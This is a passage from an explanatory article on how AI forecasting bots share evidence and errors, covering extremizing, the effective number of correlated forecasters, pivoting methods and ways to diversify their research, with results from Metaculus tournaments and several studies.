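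The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The interval implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. A team scores 18 points when, for example, it gives the actual outcome 60% and the other team gives it 50%. The same calculation for the previous year gives about 42 points. The two teams' forecasts therefore seem to have become much closer on individual questions as well as on average, unless the 2026 questions were easier to agree on.

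Nearly equal average scores do not show that the teams made independent errors. If both teams had submitted identical forecasts, every head-to-head score would have been zero and they would have made the same errors. The smaller question-by-question differences in 2026 could mean that the bots found what the Pros found, or that both groups missed the same things.

Disease forecasting has the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining models improved on a simple baseline by 34%, far less than it would have if the models' errors had been independent. The models' individual scores did not show how much their errors overlapped.

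Metaculus's data would allow a more direct test. The analyst could select questions on which the ten bots agreed closely but differed from the Pros by at least 20 points. If the Pros' forecasts were consistently more accurate across many unrelated stories, the bots probably shared a blind spot. The bots' explanations and evidence packets might then show whether they had missed something the Pros found.

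The ten Pros are a useful comparison, but they did not work independently either. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in its comments, so they may have shared errors too. They had three days per question, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Comparing the two groups would not reveal any mistake common to both.

### Should competent analysts agree?

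One objection to this testing, that competent analysts who read the same good evidence ought to agree, is largely right. If two forecasters with identical information differ widely, at least one has misjudged it. Shared evidence is no reason to reject a forecast. If a group's agreed forecasts have been calibrated over many unrelated stories, a reader can reasonably treat its next 80% forecast on a similar question as an 80% chance.

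When AI forecasters rely on the same news source, their agreement doesn't show that the source is accurate. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that all models give the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect such an error, because the models agree just as strongly when they are all wrong as when they are all right. Checking calibration can reveal a pattern of such errors, but only after the questions resolve and only if the source has already failed often enough.

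Suppose ten forecasters rely on one news agency for central bank decisions, and their agreed forecasts are calibrated for two years because the agency has an unusually well-informed correspondent. When the correspondent leaves, all ten become less accurate. Their past calibration was real, but it depended on the source, and a reader could not tell from their agreement that the source had become worse. If some of the forecasters researched each decision without the agency, the problem might be noticed earlier, because their forecasts could start to differ from the others' before the outcomes were known.

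Agreement also doesn't show whether the forecasters' analysis improves on the evidence they share. When that evidence includes a market price, the analyst can test this by scoring the price as if it were another forecaster. Good Judgment cites a finding by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Many of these forecasters could agree closely and be reasonably accurate but still be less accurate than the price alone.

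## Combining forecasts that rest on the same evidence

Someone who consults several forecasters usually needs a single probability. The obvious method is to average the forecasts, but how well this works depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds evidence that triples the odds of an event. Both reach 3 to 1, or 75%, so their average is also 75%. That is correct if they found the same evidence, because it should count only once. If their evidence is separate, the odds should triple twice, to 9 to 1, or 90%.

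Forecasters usually share some of their evidence but not all of it. If two forecasters start from even odds, and each has seen the same report that doubles the odds and separate private evidence that multiplies them by 1.5, the combined odds should be 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

Pushing an average towards 0% or 100% is known as extremizing. A common formula does this with the logarithm of the odds:

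log(P / (1 − P)) = d × average of log(f / (1 − f))

Here f is each forecast and P is the combined forecast. When both forecasts are 75%, P is 75% with d = 1 and 90% with d = 2. The case where the forecasters share some of their evidence needs d = 1.37. The right value of d therefore depends on how much evidence they share, which cannot be determined from their probabilities alone.

The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is wrong if the forecasters started from a different probability. Suppose the event has a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Two forecasters who each triple these odds reach 3 to 9, or 25%. If their evidence is separate, the combined odds should be 9 to 9, or 50%. But the formula with d = 2 gives 10%, which is just the base rate. The analyst should measure each forecast's distance from the base rate and extremize that distance.

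AI forecasters may also need extremizing for a reason unrelated to shared evidence. Alur and colleagues apply a form of it called Platt scaling to the average of ten forecasts, with d = √3, which would turn 75% into 87%. This improved their Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They attribute the improvement to language models' tendency to hedge, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right. Correcting for hedging makes sense even if all ten forecasts rest on the same articles. An analyst can check for hedging by applying the correction to single forecasts. If it improves those too, separate evidence can't fully explain the improvement in the average.

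Extremizing does not help every bot. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers after the spring 2026 tournament, bots that extremized tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30). This could be chance, since 33 features were tested on about 40 bots.

### The effective number of forecasters

Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. If each forecaster's own error has variance s², and any two forecasters' errors correlate at r, the error of their average has variance:

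s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasters would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The simple form of this result assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated.

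| Correlation r | 2 forecasters | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is equivalent to averaging fewer than 1/r independent ones, however many forecasters there are. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 2. Ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and the tenth adds only 0.02.

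The correlation used in the formula must exclude outcome noise. In the earlier derivation, two forecasters who shared no mistake still had raw errors that correlated at 0.87. Putting 0.87 into the formula would give ten such forecasters an effective number of 1.1, when the correct number is ten. For the three models that Spiro tested, the raw correlation of 0.77 gives an effective number of 1.2, while the rough estimate without outcome noise, 0.5, gives 1.5.

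The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If every forecaster's probabilities are 10 points too high, the average will also be 10 points too high, however small r is.

The same algebra shows that each added forecaster helps less than the last. Whatever the correlation, averaging n equally accurate forecasters achieves (n − 1)/n of the improvement in Brier score that averaging an unlimited number would. That is half for two forecasters, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Alur and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with their score improving sharply between one forecast and five but only modestly between five and fifteen.

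### Separating shared from private information

Averaging also gives shared evidence too much weight. Suppose five forecasters estimate the share of voters who will back a proposal in a referendum. All of them have seen a published poll that puts it at 60%, and each also has a private poll that puts it at 40%. The six polls are equally precise, so each forecaster takes the midpoint and says 50%. Their average is 50%. Someone with all six polls would say:

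(60 + 5 × 40) / 6 = 43.3%

The published poll has half the weight in the average but should have one sixth. Adding forecasters doesn't help, because with a hundred the average would still be 50%, while the estimate from all the polls would be close to 40%.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose asking each forecaster a second question: what will the others say on average? A forecaster in the example doesn't know the other private polls, and the best guess for each is the forecaster's own estimate, 50%. The others would then be expected to say (60 + 50)/2 = 55%. If the analyst knows that everyone weighted the two polls equally, the two answers are enough to recover both kinds of information:

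shared poll = 2 × 55 − 50 = 60

average private poll = 2 × 50 − 60 = 40

The analyst can then give each poll its proper weight and get 43.3%. A simpler version, minimal pivoting, moves the average away from the guesses by the distance between the two. Here it would give 50 − 5 = 45%, which removes three quarters of the error. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a stronger correction, and a stronger one would be better in this example.

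The method needs forecasters who have some private evidence and can sensibly guess what the others will estimate. If all five had seen only the published poll, they would all estimate 60% and expect the others to say 60%, leaving no gap to correct even if the poll was badly wrong. AI forecasters that read the same search summary are in this position.

Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, one with controlled information and two on real topics, and concludes that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the crowd's average. When Palley and Soll tested the method on estimates of a coin's bias, it helped most when the true value was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. Many forecasting questions are about unlikely events, where the gains may be smaller. Language models may also be poor at guessing what other forecasters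 will say, especially if they don't know which articles the others have read.

Developers of AI forecasters have a more direct option because they can save each forecaster's evidence packet. They can merge the packets, keep one copy of each original report, and have several models forecast from the result. This is equivalent to giving someone all six polls. But the merged packet is longer, so a model may overlook the important parts.

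### Accuracy and difference

The choice of forecasters matters as well as their number. By the identity used earlier, the Brier score of an average is the members' mean score minus the spread of their forecasts. For two forecasters, this becomes:

(B_A + B_B)/2 − (typical gap)²/4

Suppose forecaster A has a Brier score of 0.15 and forecaster B has a score of 0.17. If their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points, the average of the two scores 0.1375, which is better than A alone. If they differ by 10 points, the average scores 0.1575, which is worse than A alone. In general, an equal average beats the stronger forecaster only if the two Brier scores differ by less than half the squared difference between the forecasts.

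Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts with at most three from any one of their five models, using their 113 Metaculus questions. They used a logarithmic score on which a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, and which can be split into accuracy and spread in a similar way. The best combination had two forecasts from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

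They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it:

| Model removed | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 points |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but it was hard to replace because its forecasts were less like the others'. The maker of nostreambot, which finished 11th of 173 bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, included Grok for the same reason.

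Every model received the same prepared research, so the useful differences came from the models, not their sources. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro might be less interchangeable if each did its own search, but the experiment didn't test this.

The effect sizes are uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 teams using the same questions they scored it on, so some of its lead is probably luck. They give no confidence intervals and treat the ranking of the models' contributions as more reliable than the exact numbers. They also work for Mantic, a forecasting company, and the fine-tuned model is Mantic's.

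Combining a system's forecast with a prediction market's price can also improve accuracy. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A combination with about one third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, better than either. On ForecastBench's market questions, adding the price did not improve the system's score of 0.075. The system's forecasts probably already reflected the price, since it had the same score in the earlier test when it was given the price.

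### Weighting forecasters by their errors

Instead of choosing a team, the analyst can give each forecaster a weight based on past errors. For two forecasters whose own errors have standard deviations s_A and s_B, the best weight on A is:

w_A = (s_B² − r s_A s_B) / (s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B)

The rest of the weight goes to B. If A's errors are typically 20 points, B's are 10, and the correlation is 0.8, A's weight is −0.33 and B's is 1.33. A negative weight can make sense because A has much the same errors as B, only larger, so subtracting part of A's forecast removes some of the error they share. But the weight depends heavily on the correlation. If the correlation is really 0.3, A's weight should be +0.11.

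Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, estimated such weights for 15 models without search. A logistic regression, which learns one weight per model, was fitted to 160 older questions from the prediction platform Manifold. Douven then tested it on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
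| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, whether positive or negative (a correlation of 0.48). The size of the weight was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Douven concludes that the regression uses differences between the models' errors rather than simply picking the best models.

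The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The plain average did worse than that, and the regression did only slightly better. Much of the regression's gain over the plain average may have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%. It beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, which fits this explanation, since a few very confident misses can account for most of a Brier score. Douven also found a formula that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's. Its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%, and it scored 0.243, almost as well as the regression.

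Pulling every forecast towards 50% can't fully explain the regression's advantage over the plain average, because it wouldn't change the forecasts' order. With the plain average, a randomly chosen event that happened had a 0.498 chance of getting a higher probability than one that didn't, which is no better than guessing. With the regression, the chance was 0.633, a little over two standard errors better than guessing, so the weights probably contain some real information. Their link with independent errors is less certain, because a correlation of 0.48 among only 15 models could be chance. The older questions were also a poor guide, since some models may have learned their outcomes in training.

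When few questions have resolved, an analyst is safer starting with equal weights and changing them only if the new weights also do better on questions not used to choose them.

### More sources and more bots

If separate evidence is valuable, bots with more research sources should do better. Among 39 bots in autumn 2025, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.42 between the number of research sources a bot used and its total score. Prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources, and the others used 1.00. Among 42 bots in spring 2026, the correlation was 0.19, which was not statistically significant.

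The two results are compatible. With about 40 bots, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.65 for the autumn result and from −0.12 to 0.47 for the spring result. The measures also differ, because the spring survey used the average score per question, while a total score also rewards bots for answering more questions.

Neither correlation proves that using more sources improves forecasts. The autumn winners also made about 28 language-model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, so the number of sources may partly reflect general effort. A forecaster can also use more sources without getting more separate evidence.

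Bots that share more evidence can also score better. In the spring survey, bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets tended to score higher, though the correlation of 0.34 was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. If many bots check these sources, their forecasts will probably become both more accurate and more alike.

Adding more bots to a team also has limits. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with its Pros. The best bot alone scored −4.51, where 0 means equal to the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with differences too small to show which size was best. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50.

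This doesn't mean that ten is a natural limit. Metaculus added the bots in order of their rank on other questions, so each larger team included weaker members. Suppose ten bots have errors of typically 10 points, all correlated at 0.5:

| Team | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| The ten bots | 7.4 points |
| Ten more, equally accurate | 7.2 points |
| Ten more, with errors of 20 points | 10.9 points |

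Because of the correlation, even adding ten equally good bots would barely improve the average. Adding ten weaker ones makes the average worse than a typical bot in the original group. Taking the median limits the damage from a few extreme forecasts but not from many bots making the same mistake. Adding bots in random order, or adding only bots of similar accuracy, would separate the effect of group size from the effect of including weaker bots.

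### Ways to obtain more separate evidence

The simplest remedy is to let each forecaster search for itself. In Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster, ten agents each run their own searches before giving a probability. A supervisor then identifies where they disagree and searches for evidence that would resolve the disagreement, such as a correct base rate. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise keeps the ten agents' average forecast.

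| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |
| Supervisor that only reads the ten forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |

The supervisors that couldn't search did worse than the plain average, and Alur and colleagues noticed that models tend to give outlying opinions too much weight. The supervisor that could search beat the average by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Some of the benefit of averaging may come from smoothing out random variation between runs. Running ten agents on one fixed packet would show how much of the benefit depends on separate searches. Since the supervisor looks for disagreement, a mistake that all ten agents share wouldn't prompt it to investigate.

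Agents that search separately may still send similar queries, so a developer can assign each one a different line of research. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that gives two to four agents separate angles, such as historical precedents, recent indicators and reasons the obvious answer might be wrong. Another agent combines their reports and can search again. On 80 Polymarket questions, this system scored 64.99 out of 100, compared with 62.26 for a majority vote of five ordinary runs with the same model and web tools. It used 47 rounds of tool use per question, compared with 81 for the majority vote.

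The saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy. The 2.7-point difference is about two questions out of 80, and the majority vote was run only once. The score also counts only correct final answers and doesn't assess the probabilities. The final agent's extra searches may have helped as much as the separate angles did.

Giving forecasters different types of source reduces the overlap in their evidence more than giving them different search services. One forecaster might read news reports, another official statistics, and a third company filings or local-language newspapers. An error in a news agency report is then less likely to reach all three. Such a system costs more to build, and some types of source will have nothing useful on a given question.

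Giving each agent a different subset of the documents requires no extra searches, but most of the apparent gain in the experiment described earlier may have been due to chance.

Another option is to give each original source equal weight. The analyst groups copied reports as described earlier, averages the forecasts that depend mainly on the same source, and then averages the groups. Suppose eight forecasters rely on the agency report about the rate cut and forecast 80%, one relies on inflation data and forecasts 60%, and one relies on the bank's past decisions and forecasts 50%. The plain average is 75%, while weighting the sources equally gives 63%. This method prevents a widely copied story from dominating, but it gives a weak source as much influence as a strong one. The analyst must also correctly identify what each forecast rests on, which a model's explanation may not reveal.

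| Remedy | Extra cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate searches | One full search per agent | Averaging ten agents improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score by 0.0042, but some of this may be rerun noise |
| Supervisor that searches | A few more queries and model calls | A further 0.0015, possibly chance |
| Assigned angles | A planner and a final agent, but fewer tool rounds than five full runs | A small gain on 80 questions |
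| Different source types | New tools or subscriptions, and more development | Indirect: correlations of 0.42 and 0.19 between number of sources and score |
| Assigned subsets | Almost none once the documents are stored | A small gain that may be mostly chance |
| One vote per original report | Grouping the articles and tracing each forecast to its source | The arithmetic above, but no direct test in these studies |

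Any of these remedies can make forecasts differ by making some of them worse. In Tao and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.212 with results from the search service Parallel and 0.255 with results from Serper. By the rule for two forecasters, an equal average of the two versions would beat the Parallel version alone only if their forecasts typically differed by more than 29 percentage points. The analyst should therefore check how accurate forecasts made with each new source are on resolved questions, as well as how much the source changes the forecasts.
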